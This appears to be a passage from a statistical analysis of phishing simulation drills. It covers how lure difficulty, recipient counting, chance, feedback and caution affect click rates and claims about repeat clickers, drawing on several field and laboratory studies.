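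Hard lures got twice as many clicks as easy ones, but difficulty explained just 0.7% of the variance in clicking because people who received equally difficult lures still behaved differently. Only 15% of those who got a hard lure clicked. Knowing the difficulty therefore helps to interpret a company's click rate but hardly helps to predict what any one employee will do. Rozema and Davis treat an effect below 1% of the variance as evidence that training has little practical value, but that standard would also imply that the difficulty of the lure has little practical importance.

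### Correcting a click rate for difficulty

A security team might want to use difficulty ratings to adjust its click rates, so that 15% on a hard lure counts as no worse than 7% on an easy one. A simple model shows what this requires. Let $p_{gl}$ be the click rate when group $g$ receives lure $l$, let $s_g$ stand for the group's susceptibility and let $e_l$ stand for the lure's effectiveness:

$$\ln\frac{p_{gl}}{1-p_{gl}} = s_g + e_l$$

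The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a click. If the accounts team receives one lure and the sales team another, their two click rates cannot determine four unknowns. A high rate in accounts could come from susceptible people or an effective lure. At UC San Diego Health, both trained and untrained staff received every lure, so $e_l$ cancels out in a comparison of the two groups. On this scale, training made a difference of about 0.1, whereas the strongest and weakest lures differed by about 3.2.

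When groups receive different lures, a difficulty rating could supply the missing value of $e_l$, provided it doesn't come from the same clicks. Sutter and colleagues defined a lure as medium if 10% to 20% of recipients clicked, difficult if more than 20% did and easy if fewer than 10% did. Correcting click rates with these labels would be circular, because a careless group's clicks could make its lure count as "difficult", and the correction would then attribute those clicks to the lure instead of the group.

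Sutter and colleagues used the labels to train software to predict a lure's difficulty before anyone sends it. Their best model was right about 68% of the time. Always guessing "easy" would have been right 58% of the time, because 83 of the 143 labelled lures were easy.

Phish Scale ratings avoid this circularity if raters assign them before the drill. The clicks can then show that a rating was wrong, so checking the scale against click rates doesn't rule out using it to correct them. But the correction also needs an expected click rate for each difficulty level, which has to come from real people's clicks. Suppose a company uses the fintech results as its standard, with expected rates of 15% for a hard lure and 7% for an easy one. It gets 12% with a hard lure in January and 9% with an easy one in June. The recorded rate has fallen by a quarter, but it has risen from 0.8 to 1.3 times the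 expected rate, which suggests that the staff have become more susceptible.

That conclusion assumes that the June lure was a typical easy one and that fintech employees are a suitable standard for this company. If easy lures commonly get anything from 4% to 12%, the June result is unremarkable. Steves and colleagues expected each level to have a range of click rates, such as below 10% for the least difficult. Such a range can reassure a manager who is alarmed by 15% on a hard lure, but it is too wide to confirm an improvement of 2 or 3 points.

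The same lure can also be harder for one department to spot than for another. Rozema and Davis found that rating premise alignment for thousands of employees was more complex than expected because their roles and usual emails differed. Sutter and colleagues therefore reject the idea that a fair test must be the same for everyone. A fake invoice, for example, may make the accounts team look more careless than the laboratory. Sending every department the same email, as the British guide mentioned earlier recommends, standardises the wording but not its relevance to each department. In the model, $e$ then depends on the group as well as the lure and no longer cancels out.

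Randomly formed groups don't have this problem, because each contains a similar mix of jobs. A fairer comparison of departments would use several lures, with premises that suit different kinds of work.

### Who counts as a recipient

A click rate depends partly on who is counted in the denominator. In *Phishing in an Academic Community*, Diaz, Sherman and Joshi (2018) sent phishing emails to 1,350 undergraduates at an American university, using three lures with 450 recipients each. Of these students, 741 clicked, which is 55% of all recipients and 59% of the 1,246 who opened the message. Among the 482 openers who later answered a survey, 70% had clicked.

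| Lure | Share of those sent it | Share of openers | Share of survey respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PayPal bill | 45% | 49% | 46% |
| Gift card linked to a campus festival | 78% | 83% | 78% |
| Expiring university account | 42% | 46% | 75% |
| All three | 55% | 59% | 70% |

Counting only openers made little difference to the click rate here because 92% of the students opened the message. If only 35% had opened it, counting only openers would have nearly tripled the rate.

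The click rate rises from 59% among openers to 70% among survey respondents for two reasons. Recipients of the gift-card lure, which most openers clicked, made up 34% of openers but 47% of respondents. That alone would raise the overall rate to about 64%. The rest of the increase comes from the account lure, where 61% of clickers answered the survey, compared with only 17% of openers who hadn't clicked. Diaz and colleagues suggest that people who answer surveys may be less cautious and more willing to act on opportunities. If so, respondents should have clicked more often than openers in general on every lure, but they did so only on the account lure and clicked slightly less often on the other two.

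Some messages count as sent but never reach anyone. In two months of the UC San Diego Health study, Microsoft's filter quarantined nearly all the lures for one of the four control tracks. Ho and colleagues excluded those employees for the affected month. If they had counted them as recipients who didn't click, the control group's click rate for that month would have been about a quarter too low. A true rate of 12%, for example, would have appeared as 9%, a big enough error to make training look harmful.

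Inactive accounts also lower the rate. Ho and colleagues used personnel records to exclude people who were not active, full-time employees, and they also excluded anyone who did not log in to the email system during the study. Suppose an organisation sends a drill to 1,000 accounts, 150 of which belong to people who have left, and 85 people click. The click rate is 8.5% of accounts but 10% of current employees. If the IT team deletes the old accounts before the next drill, the rate will rise by 1.5 percentage points with no change in behaviour.

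An annual report may also count people rather than messages. At UC San Diego Health, about 13% of messages led to a click, but the share of employees who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after eight months. An organisation that doubles its drills will therefore find that more of its staff "failed this year", even if they handle each message just as well as before.

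### Holidays, seasons and warnings from colleagues

Employees on holiday are still on the mailing list, so they lower the click rate if they don't check their email before the drill closes. If they make up a fifth of the staff, a click rate of 10% among those at work becomes 8% overall. A longer counting period would include some of them after they return. Sutter and colleagues kept their links active for two weeks, which they considered ample because earlier studies had found that most responses come within 24 hours. They also chose the weekday and time of each mailing at random, so that no lure benefited from always arriving at a busy hour.

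The date also affects how believable a lure is. The gift-card message that Diaz and colleagues sent mentioned a festival that Friday, and the same wording would have made little sense a month later. Messages about tax forms, bonuses or benefits enrolment are also seasonal, so an identical lure can have a different premise alignment when it is sent at another time of year.

Recipients also warn one another. Within hours of the gift-card email, the students who organised campus events were posting warnings online, and the IT department and campus police had issued alerts. Most of the students who clicked had already done so by then. The account lure went out later, and Diaz and colleagues acknowledge that the commotion may have made its recipients more alert. Its click rate was 42%, compared with 78% for the gift card. Because each lure went out on a different day, it is impossible to tell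 from the figures how much of that gap came from the wording and how much from the warnings.

Sutter and colleagues sent each lure at the same time to all the groups they wanted to compare, which limited the effect of employees alerting each other. Rozema and Davis spread their mailings over about three months, which gave employees more time to alert colleagues, but the researchers saw similar patterns throughout.

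Whether to prevent warnings depends on the purpose of the drill. In a real attack, a colleague's warning is part of the organisation's defence, so a drill meant to estimate risk should allow it. If the drill ranks individuals, warnings unfairly favour people who open their email late. Warnings also make the results less certain than they would be if each recipient had decided independently. If one warning stops thirty people from clicking, their results amount to little more than one observation.

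### When the click rate falls

A click rate can fall because people have learned to recognise drills rather than phishing. Staff may remember a template, notice that the test always comes in the first week of the month, or expect another test. Sutter and colleagues found that groups with access to training material clicked less over time, although most people who were offered a lesson never completed one. They suspect that the follow-up message alerted people to the drills. It told those in the training groups that they had fallen for a simulation, whereas the control group was told nothing.

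The groups in the UC San Diego Health trial differed in the same way, because clickers in the control group saw only an error page. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds. An employee could learn in that time that the employer runs drills, but hardly how to examine a link. Some of the 1.7-point improvement may therefore come from knowing about the drills rather than from being better at spotting phishing.

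These possibilities make vendors' before-and-after figures hard to interpret. TechRadar reports Kaspersky's claim that regular training and drills reduce susceptibility from 60% to between 5% and 7%. That fall is far larger than the effect in either of the randomised experiments described here. Unless the drills used comparable lures and included an untrained group, part of the fall could come from easier messages or familiar templates. Dawkins and Haney (2026), in *Beyond the Click*, call the value of such training a "hotly-debated topic".

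To compare two click rates fairly, an organisation should use equally difficult lures, count the same kind of recipients, allow the same time for clicks and keep its filter settings unchanged. It should also avoid comparing a holiday period with a normal working week. The lure is the hardest to keep constant, because an email becomes familiar when the same people receive it twice, and a new one may differ in difficulty.

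One solution is to randomly split the staff in two and swap the lures. In March, one half receives lure A and the other half lure B. In September, each half receives the lure it hasn't seen. Suppose 20% of recipients click on A in March and 16% in September, while the rate for B falls from 10% to 8%. Both rates have fallen by a fifth, and the lures were the same in both months, so the fall can't come from switching to lures that are easier to spot. It could still come from people telling colleagues about the March emails, or from staff expecting drills. To find out whether training caused it, the organisation would also need a group that received the same lures without the training.

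## Whether clicking reveals a stable trait in a person

Many organisations act on the drill results of individual employees. CREST surveyed security-awareness professionals and found that over 90% of organisations used sanctions in their security campaigns. Organisations also escalated their response to repeat clickers, with more training or penalties. This makes sense only if clicking reflects something lasting about the person. Testing that requires comparing how often the same people click again with how often they would do so by chance.

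### Repeat clicks by chance alone

Suppose that 1,000 employees are equally susceptible and that each has a 10% probability of clicking in every drill, whatever happened in earlier ones. The probability that an employee clicks at least twice in five drills is 1 minus the probabilities of no click and of exactly one:

$$P(\text{2 or more}) = 1 - 0.9^5 - 5 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.081$$

If 1,000 employees each have a 10% chance of clicking in any drill, regardless of their earlier results, about 81 will click at least twice in five drills. They will look like repeat clickers, although they are no more susceptible than the other 919. After ten drills, about 264 will have clicked at least twice. Microsoft's default rule of two failures in a row would flag about 97 over a year of monthly drills.

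Clicks will also seem to come from a small group. The five drills produce about 500 clicks, all from 41% of the staff, and the 81 repeat clickers account for a third of the clicks.

If the company now sends the 81 people on a course, the course will appear to work even if it teaches them nothing. They clicked in 42% of the first five drills because the company selected them for clicking, but their probability of clicking in the sixth is still 10%. Their click rate will therefore fall by about three quarters without any help from the course.

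### How many drills it takes to measure a person

Employees differ in susceptibility. The beta-binomial model shows how well a series of drills can detect these differences. In this model, each employee has their own click probability, which stays the same from drill to drill. The probabilities vary across the staff according to a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The average click probability is $\mu = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and a larger $\alpha+\beta$ means that employees are more alike.

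An employee's recorded click rate varies for two reasons. Employees have different probabilities, and each employee's results also vary by chance, which matters less as the number of drills, $n$, grows:

$$\text{variance between people} = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\alpha+\beta+1}$$

$$\text{variance from chance} = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\mu(1-\mu)(\alpha+\beta)}{\alpha+\beta+1}$$

Reliability is the first variance as a share of the total, which simplifies to:

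$$\text{reliability} = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}$$

If $\alpha+\beta = 9$, reliability is 0.10 after one drill, 0.36 after five and 0.53 after ten. Reaching 0.80 would take 36 drills, or three years at one a month. By then, some employees will have left and others will have changed roles or habits.

A value of 9 seems realistic, based on the university data that Hydari and colleagues analysed. Employees who had clicked in one drill clicked in the next 20.04% of the time, compared with 9.25% for those who hadn't. In the model, the gap between these two rates equals the reliability of a single drill, $1/(\alpha+\beta+1)$. The gap of 10.8 percentage points therefore gives a reliability of 0.11 and an $\alpha+\beta$ of about 8. This estimate is rough because the lures varied and clicking led to a training page that may have changed people's behaviour.

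### What a record can justify

The model also gives the best estimate of one person's click probability. After $x$ clicks in $n$ drills, it is:

$$\frac{x+\alpha}{n+\alpha+\beta}$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 8.1$, the average click probability is 10%. An employee who clicked in two of five drills has a recorded click rate of 40% but an estimated click probability of 21%. For an employee who never clicked, the estimate is 6%. About one in seven employees with exactly two clicks is less susceptible than the average colleague.

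With these values, about 112 of 1,000 employees click at least twice in five drills, compared with 81 if everyone is equally likely to click. This difference is small, so the number of people who click at least twice is a poor guide to whether employees differ. The number who click three or more times is a better guide, because it is about 29 with these values and 9 if everyone is equally likely to click.

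As a group, the 112 repeat clickers are more susceptible than their colleagues and will click in about 23% of later drills, more than twice the average. A company could reasonably give them stricter mail filtering or a safer way to log in, because these measures help on average and do little harm to someone who didn't need them. A penalty or a mark on a personnel file is harder to justify, because the company has to be right about the individual. The evidence about an individual is even weaker if employees received different lures or if software produced some of the clicks.

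### What field studies found

*Phishing in Organizations*, by Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, reports how often the same employees clicked. A company with more than 56,000 employees picked 14,733 of them at random and sent each one eight simulated phishing emails between July 2019 and October 2020. The first six arrived in random order and at random times over twelve months, and the last two over the following three. Employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails. At least one click came from 4,729 people, and 1,448 of them clicked at least twice.

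Lain and colleagues took the 1,448 participants who clicked at least twice as support for the existence of repeat clickers, but gave no chance baseline. If every participant had a 5.67% probability of clicking each lure, about 1,055 would click at least twice. The company had also randomly assigned two thirds of the participants to see warnings on the lures, and people without warnings clicked about three times as often. Allowing for this raises the baseline to about 1,220. The observed number is about 19% above that, which is evidence of real differences between participants, but chance and the warnings would account for most of the 1,448.

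The study also found that employees aged 18 and 19 clicked the most, and that employees who mainly used one specialised program, such as shop staff, clicked more than others. These differences were statistically significant, but the test statistics imply that age and type of computer use each explained only about 0.15% of the variation in clicking, so neither would help much to identify susceptible individuals.

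In the UC San Diego Health trial, Ho and colleagues found that 25.9% of employees clicked at least twice over the eight months and 3.5% at least four times. They didn't compare these figures with chance, but the click rates of the different lures give a rough baseline. If all employees were equally susceptible, about 25% would click at least twice and less than 1% at least four times. The share who clicked at least twice is therefore close to what chance would produce, while the share who clicked at least four times is several times higher. One employee failed every drill, although software that opens links automatically could also produce such a record.

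Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people who had failed at least five drills in two years took an intensive course. They still failed the next five drills more often than their coworkers. If they had failed the earlier drills by chance alone, their failure rate would have fallen to the average.

In *Going Spear Phishing* (2014), Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues followed 1,359 employees of an organisation based in Washington, DC, through three trials of spear phishing (phishing tailored to its recipients) in 2011. In the first trial, 60% of recipients clicked on a message about changes to their timecard. In the other two, 32% and 37% clicked on links to articles about the company's ranking. The researchers randomly assigned people who clicked to see either one of four training pages or a short notice that they had been phished, and found no significant difference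 between the training pages and the notice.

Caputo and colleagues found that about 11% of participants clicked in all three trials and 22% never clicked. They concluded that many people were "all-clickers" or "nonclickers" whatever training they received. In the third trial, 52% of those who had clicked in both earlier trials clicked again, compared with 25% of those who had clicked in neither. This difference rules out pure chance as an explanation, but chance would still have put some people in each group. Multiplying the three click rates gives about 7% all-clickers by chance, and multiplying the shares who didn't click gives about 17% nonclickers.

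| Study | Record | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Phishing in Organizations* | Two or more clicks in eight drills | 9.8% | About 8% |
| Ho and colleagues | Two or more clicks in eight months | 25.9% | About 25% |
| Ho and colleagues | Four or more clicks in eight months | 3.5% | Less than 1% |
| Caputo and colleagues | Clicks in all three trials | 11% | About 7% |
| Caputo and colleagues | No clicks in three trials | 22% | About 17% |

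The correlation between a person's results in two trials, estimated from the figures in Caputo and colleagues, averaged 0.12 and ranged from 0.07 to 0.15 depending on the pair of trials. That is close to the 0.11 from the university, even though the lures and click rates were very different.

Other research treats repeat clickers as a distinct type of person. *The enduring mystery of the repeat Clickers* (Canham, Fiore and colleagues, 2019) argues that they are a persistent minority who click either because of their traits or because those traits combine with culture, the situation or the attacker's tactics. *Phishing for Long Tails* (Canham, Posey and colleagues, 2021) examined repeat clickers alongside "protective stewards", who resist phishing and help to defend the organisation. According to Cyber Ways, a podcast on which Canham and Posey discussed the study, most clicks came from a minority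 of users. The podcast's summary doesn't give the share of clicks that a minority would produce by chance, and a minority would also account for most clicks in the example of 1,000 identical employees.

Canham, Dawkins and Jacobs (2024), in *Not All Victims Are Created Equal*, looked for traits that distinguish repeat clickers. They surveyed people at a university, then sent them four phishing messages and four control messages over four weeks. Repeat clickers spent less time working online, checked email more often, enjoyed effortful thinking less and believed more strongly that they controlled what happened to them. The abstract mentions no chance baseline either. If $\alpha+\beta$ is about 9, four drills have a reliability of only 0.31, so the repeat clickers must have included many people who were just unlucky, which makes real differences in personality harder to detect. Comparing many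 traits at once also makes it more likely that one will differ by chance, so these findings need replication.

### Busy days and well-timed lures

After the trials, Caputo and colleagues interviewed 31 all-clickers, 20 nonclickers and 17 people who had clicked in only the first two trials. The most common reasons for clicking were interest in the subject and a lack of careful attention. Many said they had been working quickly, distracted by other tasks or trying to get through their email. They generally knew how to check a message, for instance by looking at the sender, but hadn't done so at the time. The interviewees were explaining their own behavior, often months later, and it is easier to admit to being busy than to being fooled.

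The nonclickers were not necessarily good at recognising phishing. Most remembered none of the emails, and had probably either deleted them unread or rarely clicked links at all. Most of those who did remember the timecard message had gone directly to the timecard website to check. This habit is stable and useful, but it protects people without requiring them to judge whether a message is genuine.

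The review by Zhuo and colleagues covers mixed results on email load and a study in which people with a heavier workload were less inclined to follow security policies. Another study found fewer clicks in spring and summer than in autumn, though the number of phishing emails people receive also varies over the year. As for lasting traits, several experiments found that less impulsive people detected phishing better. More than half of the personality studies in the review had small samples or unrealistic settings.

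How well a lure fits its recipient can also change from day to day. A fake delivery notice is most convincing to someone expecting a parcel, so the same drill might have caught different people a week later.

Such influences are hard to separate from chance in drill records. If an employee's probability of clicking is 2% on quiet days and 18% on busy ones, and half of all days are busy, their record over many drills will look like that of a colleague whose probability is always 10%. A busy period that lasts for months can look like a trait, because it produces clicks in several drills in a row. To tell the two apart, researchers could check whether people's results agree more between drills close together in time than between drills a year apart. If a lasting trait explains the clicks, the agreement should be about the same in both cases.

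People may also be susceptible to some kinds of message and not to others. Hydari and colleagues coded each of their 17 lures for five tactics: authority, urgency, money, curiosity and references to the organisation's own affairs. They estimated how much a click in one drill raised the probability of a click in the next. The increase was 4.1 percentage points when the two lures had no tactics in common and 11.1 points when they used exactly the same tactics. Hydari and colleagues conclude that phishing susceptibility is a bundle of vulnerabilities rather than a single trait. A series of similar lures would therefore make employees' records look more consistent but reveal less about how they respond to other attacks.

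### How a drill changes the person it measures

Every click at the university led to a page of advice, so only people who had clicked saw the page, which makes its effect hard to evaluate. People who click again may have been more susceptible all along, or the experience may have changed them. Hydari and colleagues tried to separate the second possibility, called state dependence, from lasting differences in susceptibility.

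A common way to remove lasting differences between employees is to compare each one with their own average, but this fails when there are few drills per person. Suppose someone clicks in two of ten drills by chance. Setting aside a drill in which they clicked leaves one click in nine, or 11%, while setting aside one in which they didn't leaves two in nine, or 22%, so clicking seems to make people more careful even though it had no effect. In the university data, this method gave a fall of 8.8 points after a click, which Hydari and colleagues rejected as a statistical artefact.

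They combined two other methods. The first, correlated random effects, estimates each employee's lasting tendency from information such as whether they clicked in their first drill, how many drills they received, and their department and job. The second, a marginal structural model, accounts for the influence of earlier clicks and reports on later ones. It gives less weight to behaviour that the employee's history made more likely. For example, if an employee's job and the current lure suggest a 12% probability of a click, but their history raises it to 30%, a click contributes a factor of 0.12/0.30 = 0.4 to their weight, and not clicking contributes 0.88/0.70, or about 1.26. After weighting, clicking should no longer be related to the recorded history.

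| Adjustment | Estimated effect of a click on the probability of clicking next time |
|---|---|
| Neither method | +11.6 points |
| Lasting differences only | +1.4 points |
| Recorded history only | +9.8 points |
| Both | +7.1 points |

Adjusting for both gives a larger effect than adjusting for lasting differences alone because the model with both adjustments leaves out a separate term for each employee's unexplained tendency to click. The model behind the 1.4-point figure includes that term, but standard software can't combine it with the weights. The model with both adjustments therefore relies on recorded information alone, and any lasting difference that this information misses is included in the estimated effect of clicking. Hydari and colleagues therefore treat 1.4 and 7.1 points as the lower and upper bounds of the true effect.

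They conclude that lasting differences between employees explain most repeat clicking. This holds at the lower bound, where such differences explain about 88% of the unadjusted 11.6 points, but not at the upper bound, where they explain about 39%. Both estimates assume that nothing important is missing from the records. An unrecorded stressful project that spans two drills would violate this assumption, because it could cause both clicks without being a lasting trait or an effect of the first click.

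Even the lower bound suggests that clicking makes people slightly more likely to click again. Hydari and colleagues think the drills may embolden people, because a click leads to a friendly page and has no bad consequences. In support of this, the effect was larger for employees who kept the page open for 20 to 290 seconds (8.0 points) than for those who closed it within ten seconds or let it time out (6.9 points). But employees chose how long to stay, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

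Every clicker at the university saw a page, so the data also can't separate the effect of the page from that of the click. The company study could, because a random half of its participants saw a training page if they performed a dangerous action, such as entering a password. In that half, 801 people clicked at least twice, compared with 647 in the other half. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of the respondents who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Lain and colleagues suggest that this false sense of security explains the extra clicks, although only 151 people completed the questionnaire. The training pages at UC San Diego Health slightly reduced clicks, so the effect may depend on the page or the workforce.

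Feedback also affects how reliable a drill appears. If the page shown after a click helps people, they will click less next time, making their results less consistent across drills even though the training is working. If the page reassures them, they will click more and appear to have a fixed trait. To measure lasting differences between people, an organisation could withhold feedback until the end of a series of drills, or give everyone the same lesson whether or not they clicked.

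## Telling fraud from legitimate mail, and being cautious about everything

A drill can't distinguish employees who recognise fraud from those who distrust all their mail, because every message in it is fraudulent. To measure skill, a tester also needs to know how the same person treats legitimate mail.

### Separating skill from caution

Signal detection theory measures skill and caution separately. It assumes that every email arouses some amount of suspicion, and that the reader treats an email as suspect when this exceeds a personal threshold. Fraudulent emails arouse more suspicion on average, but the amounts vary, so some fraudulent emails seem harmless and some legitimate ones look odd. Skill is the difference between the average suspicion aroused by fraudulent emails and by legitimate ones. A lower threshold means the reader is more cautious.

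In the standard version, suspicion follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is centred on 0 for legitimate mail and on $d'$ for fraudulent mail. Let $k$ be the threshold, $H$ the share of fraudulent messages that the reader treats as suspect, and $F$ the share of legitimate ones. If $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$, then:

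$$H = \Phi(d' - k) \qquad F = \Phi(-k)$$

The function $z$ reverses $\Phi$. For example, $z(0.9) = 1.28$, because 90% of the distribution lies below 1.28. Applying $z$ to both equations and subtracting removes the threshold and leaves discrimination:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Response bias is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages, $k - d'/2$, which works out as:

$$c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

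A $d'$ of 0 means the reader can't tell fraudulent mail from legitimate mail at all. A negative $c$ means the reader leans towards suspicion, and a positive $c$ means they lean towards trust.

Suppose three employees each click 10% of phishing links and treat the other 90% as suspect, but differ in how they handle legitimate mail:

| Employee | Phishing links clicked | Legitimate mail treated as suspect | $d'$ | $c$ |
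|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| B | 10% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| C | 10% | 90% | 0 | −1.28 |

A, B and C have the same click rate, but A has twice B's discrimination, and C has none and distrusts nine messages in ten. In the model, the click rate is $\Phi(c - d'/2)$, so infinitely many combinations of skill and caution produce the same rate.

This also means that a drop in the click rate doesn't show whether staff have become more skilled or only more cautious. Suppose an organisation's staff click 20% of phishing links and treat 10% of legitimate mail as suspect, which gives a $d'$ of 2.12. Training then halves the click rate to 10%. If the staff have become more skilled, with a $d'$ of 2.56, they still treat 10% of legitimate mail as suspect, but if they have only become more cautious, their $d'$ is still 2.12 and that share has doubled to 20%.

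### What caution costs

Most mail is legitimate, so even a small tendency to distrust it causes many false alarms. Hakim, Ebner and colleagues (2020), in *The Phishing Email Suspicion Test (PEST)*, cite an estimate that 1 email in 392 is phishing. At that rate, employee A would wrongly suspect about 39 of every 392 emails, and employee B about 196. Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2019), in *Better Beware*, point out that people who overestimate the threat bear needless burdens, which may make them less willing and able to respond over time.

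Extra caution can still be worth the price. Let $p$ be the share of mail that is fraudulent, $C_F$ the cost of wrongly suspecting a legitimate message and $C_M$ the cost of missing a fraudulent one. The response bias with the lowest expected cost is:

$$c_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{C_F}{C_M}\right)$$

With 1 fraudulent email in 392, employee A's $c$ of 0 is ideal if a missed fraud does 391 times as much harm as a false alarm. If it does 5,000 times as much, as it might in a team that approves large payments, the best $c$ is about −1, and employee A should treat about 39% of legitimate mail as suspect.

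Whether training should aim at skill or caution therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, suggest that reducing response bias has a greater net benefit than increasing sensitivity, the ability to tell fraud from legitimate mail. If so, a change in caution would be a worthwhile result, but a click rate still wouldn't show how much legitimate mail people had begun to distrust.

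The model also simplifies how people decide. *Many phish in the 𝒞* criticises existing applications to phishing for assuming that each person always decides in the same way, and for combining the effects of different persuasion tactics in a single value of $d'$. The assumption of consistency is doubtful if people are more careful on quiet days than on busy ones. When a person's threshold varies from message to message with a standard deviation of $\tau$, their measured discrimination falls to $d'/\sqrt{1+\tau^2}$. Someone with a true $d'$ of 2 and a $\tau$ of 1 would score only 1.41. A low score can therefore result from inconsistent caution or from poor skill.

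### What laboratory tests have found

*Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2016) reports two online experiments that used a mix of fraudulent and legitimate emails. In one, 152 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, read a cartoon about how to spot phishing and then went through 40 emails to a fictional office worker. For each email, they said whether it was phishing, what they would do with it, how confident they were, and how bad the consequences would be if it was phishing and they fell for it.

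Participants acted cautiously, but they were not good enough at telling phishing from legitimate emails to protect themselves. Those who were better at it tended to be more confident. Those who expected worse consequences were less willing to treat emails as legitimate, as the cost formula predicts. Results also differed depending on whether participants judged an email or chose what to do with it. This matters for comparisons with drills, which record only actions. A person may delete an email they think is probably genuine, or click on one they suspect in order to find out.

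*Better Beware* uses the same data to test whether participants knew when they were right. They were consistently overconfident on phishing emails, and across all emails their confidence only weakly distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. Asking employees to report messages they feel unsure about would miss many frauds, because people often feel sure when they are wrong. Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, found similar discrimination in a different group of participants, but the scores were unrelated to malicious software on their computers.

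Hakim and colleagues gave 97 undergraduates at the University of Arizona a longer test. Each student rated 160 emails, half of them phishing, on a scale from 1 ("definitely safe") to 4 ("definitely suspicious"). The students were right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If they misjudged phishing and legitimate emails equally often, that accuracy corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.6. The most convincing phishing email averaged 1.46, close to the 1.38 of the safest-looking legitimate email, while one legitimate email averaged 3.26.

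The choice of legitimate emails also affects the score. Half of the legitimate emails in the Arizona test were real ones from the researchers' inboxes, and the rest were phishing emails that the researchers had rewritten to correct the grammar and soften the tone. Students found the rewritten emails more suspicious than the real ones. Odd-looking legitimate mail therefore makes everyone appear less skilled, just as an effective lure makes everyone appear more susceptible. Two people's $d'$ values are comparable only if their tests contained equally difficult emails of both kinds.

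To reduce this problem, Hakim and colleagues fitted a model instead of scoring students by $d'$. The model gives each student a bias, which is a general tendency to call emails suspicious, and a slope, which measures how closely the student's ratings follow each email's average rating. They argue that these scores depend little on which emails a student saw. But the slope measures agreement with other students, who were often wrong. A student who recognized the phishing email rated 1.46 on average would have differed from that average, which could have lowered their slope.

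The model also showed that an email seemed slightly less suspicious to students after a very suspicious one, and that students tended to repeat their previous rating. Similar effects may occur when people work through a full inbox in the morning, but they are less likely when messages arrive one at a time.

Measuring both kinds of error can also reconcile conflicting results. Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, describe one laboratory study in which the ability to tell phishing from legitimate email declined with age and another in which older people detected more phishing emails. Both findings could be true if older people distrust all mail more. Suppose younger people suspect 70% of phishing and 30% of legitimate emails, while older people suspect 80% and 50%. The older group catches more phishing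 but is worse at telling the two kinds of email apart, with a $d'$ of 0.84 against 1.05 for the younger group.

Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, took the same approach with 20 phishing and 20 genuine emails, and scored susceptibility to phishing separately from errors on genuine emails. Tests of this length compare groups well but measure individuals only roughly. With 20 emails of each kind, employee A's $d'$ of 2.56 would have a 95% margin of error of about ±1, and even the large difference between A and B would not be statistically significant. A test with 160 emails would halve the margin, but few organisations could ask all their staff to take one that long.

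### When people know it is a test

People asked to judge 40 emails for fraud will examine them more deliberately than they would 40 emails in their inbox on a Monday morning. Canfield and colleagues' 2016 data include a small example of this. To check that participants were paying attention, the researchers included a message that told readers to mark it as not phishing. Many participants found it suspicious and marked it as phishing, so the researchers had to discard the check.

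The best strategy also depends on the proportion of emails that are fraudulent. To get as many answers right as possible, a participant should set $c$ at 0 if half of the emails are fraudulent. If only 1 in 392 were fraudulent, the best $c$ for someone with A's discrimination would be 2.33, and they would catch 15% of the fraudulent emails. A person's response bias in a test is a poor guide to their caution at work, because real inboxes have a different mix of emails and a wrong answer in the laboratory has no consequences.

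Discrimination should, in theory, carry over from the laboratory to everyday email better than caution does, because $d'$ doesn't depend on the threshold. But discrimination also depends on how closely people look. Someone who doesn't look at the sender's address can't use it as evidence, even if they know what to look for. *Better Beware* cites research suggesting that people detect deception better when they know that some has occurred, because they interpret the available clues better. If that applies to email, forewarning makes people more skilled as well as more cautious, and a laboratory test that forewarns them overestimates the skill they use on an ordinary day.

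In one of the 2016 experiments, some participants were told how common phishing was among the emails. This form of forewarning made no clear difference. But everyone in that experiment had to say whether each email was phishing, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have behaved if they hadn't been expecting phishing.

*Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* compared a laboratory-style test with a covert one. In the role-playing version, 425 people on Mechanical Turk played an employee called Pat Jones and looked at screenshots of four legitimate emails and one phishing email. The researchers told them the study was about email habits and never mentioned security. Participants ticked what they would do, with clicking as one option. Half of them saw a warning on the phishing email that its sender was unverified. For each of the four phishing emails tested, the warning significantly reduced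 the share of participants who said they would click.

For the covert version, they paid 488 other people to take what looked like a short survey. Ten days later, they sent them a phishing email that appeared to come from Mechanical Turk. The warning made less difference this time, and the roughly 12-point gap in click rates described earlier was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The researchers suggest that the email caught people off guard, whereas the role-play had encouraged participants to concentrate on each message.

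That explanation is plausible, but only 180 people opened the email in the covert test, too few to establish it. A rough 95% interval for the effect of the warning runs from a fall of 26 percentage points in the click rate to a rise of 3, so the effect could have been as large as in the role-play. The versions also differed in other ways, such as the apparent sender. Without the warning, they gave similar results for the same type of message. In the role-play, 44% said they would click, and 48.9% of real openers did. If role-playing distorted anything here, it was probably the effect of the warning more than the basic click rate. A company that chose its email warnings from role-play results might then find them less effective in real use.

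Forewarning can also affect behaviour in a real inbox. Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues (2019), in *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, ran a field experiment with more than 10,000 employees of a Dutch ministry. Information about phishing and a simulated experience of it each substantially reduced the share of employees who gave away their password, and combining them had no larger effect.

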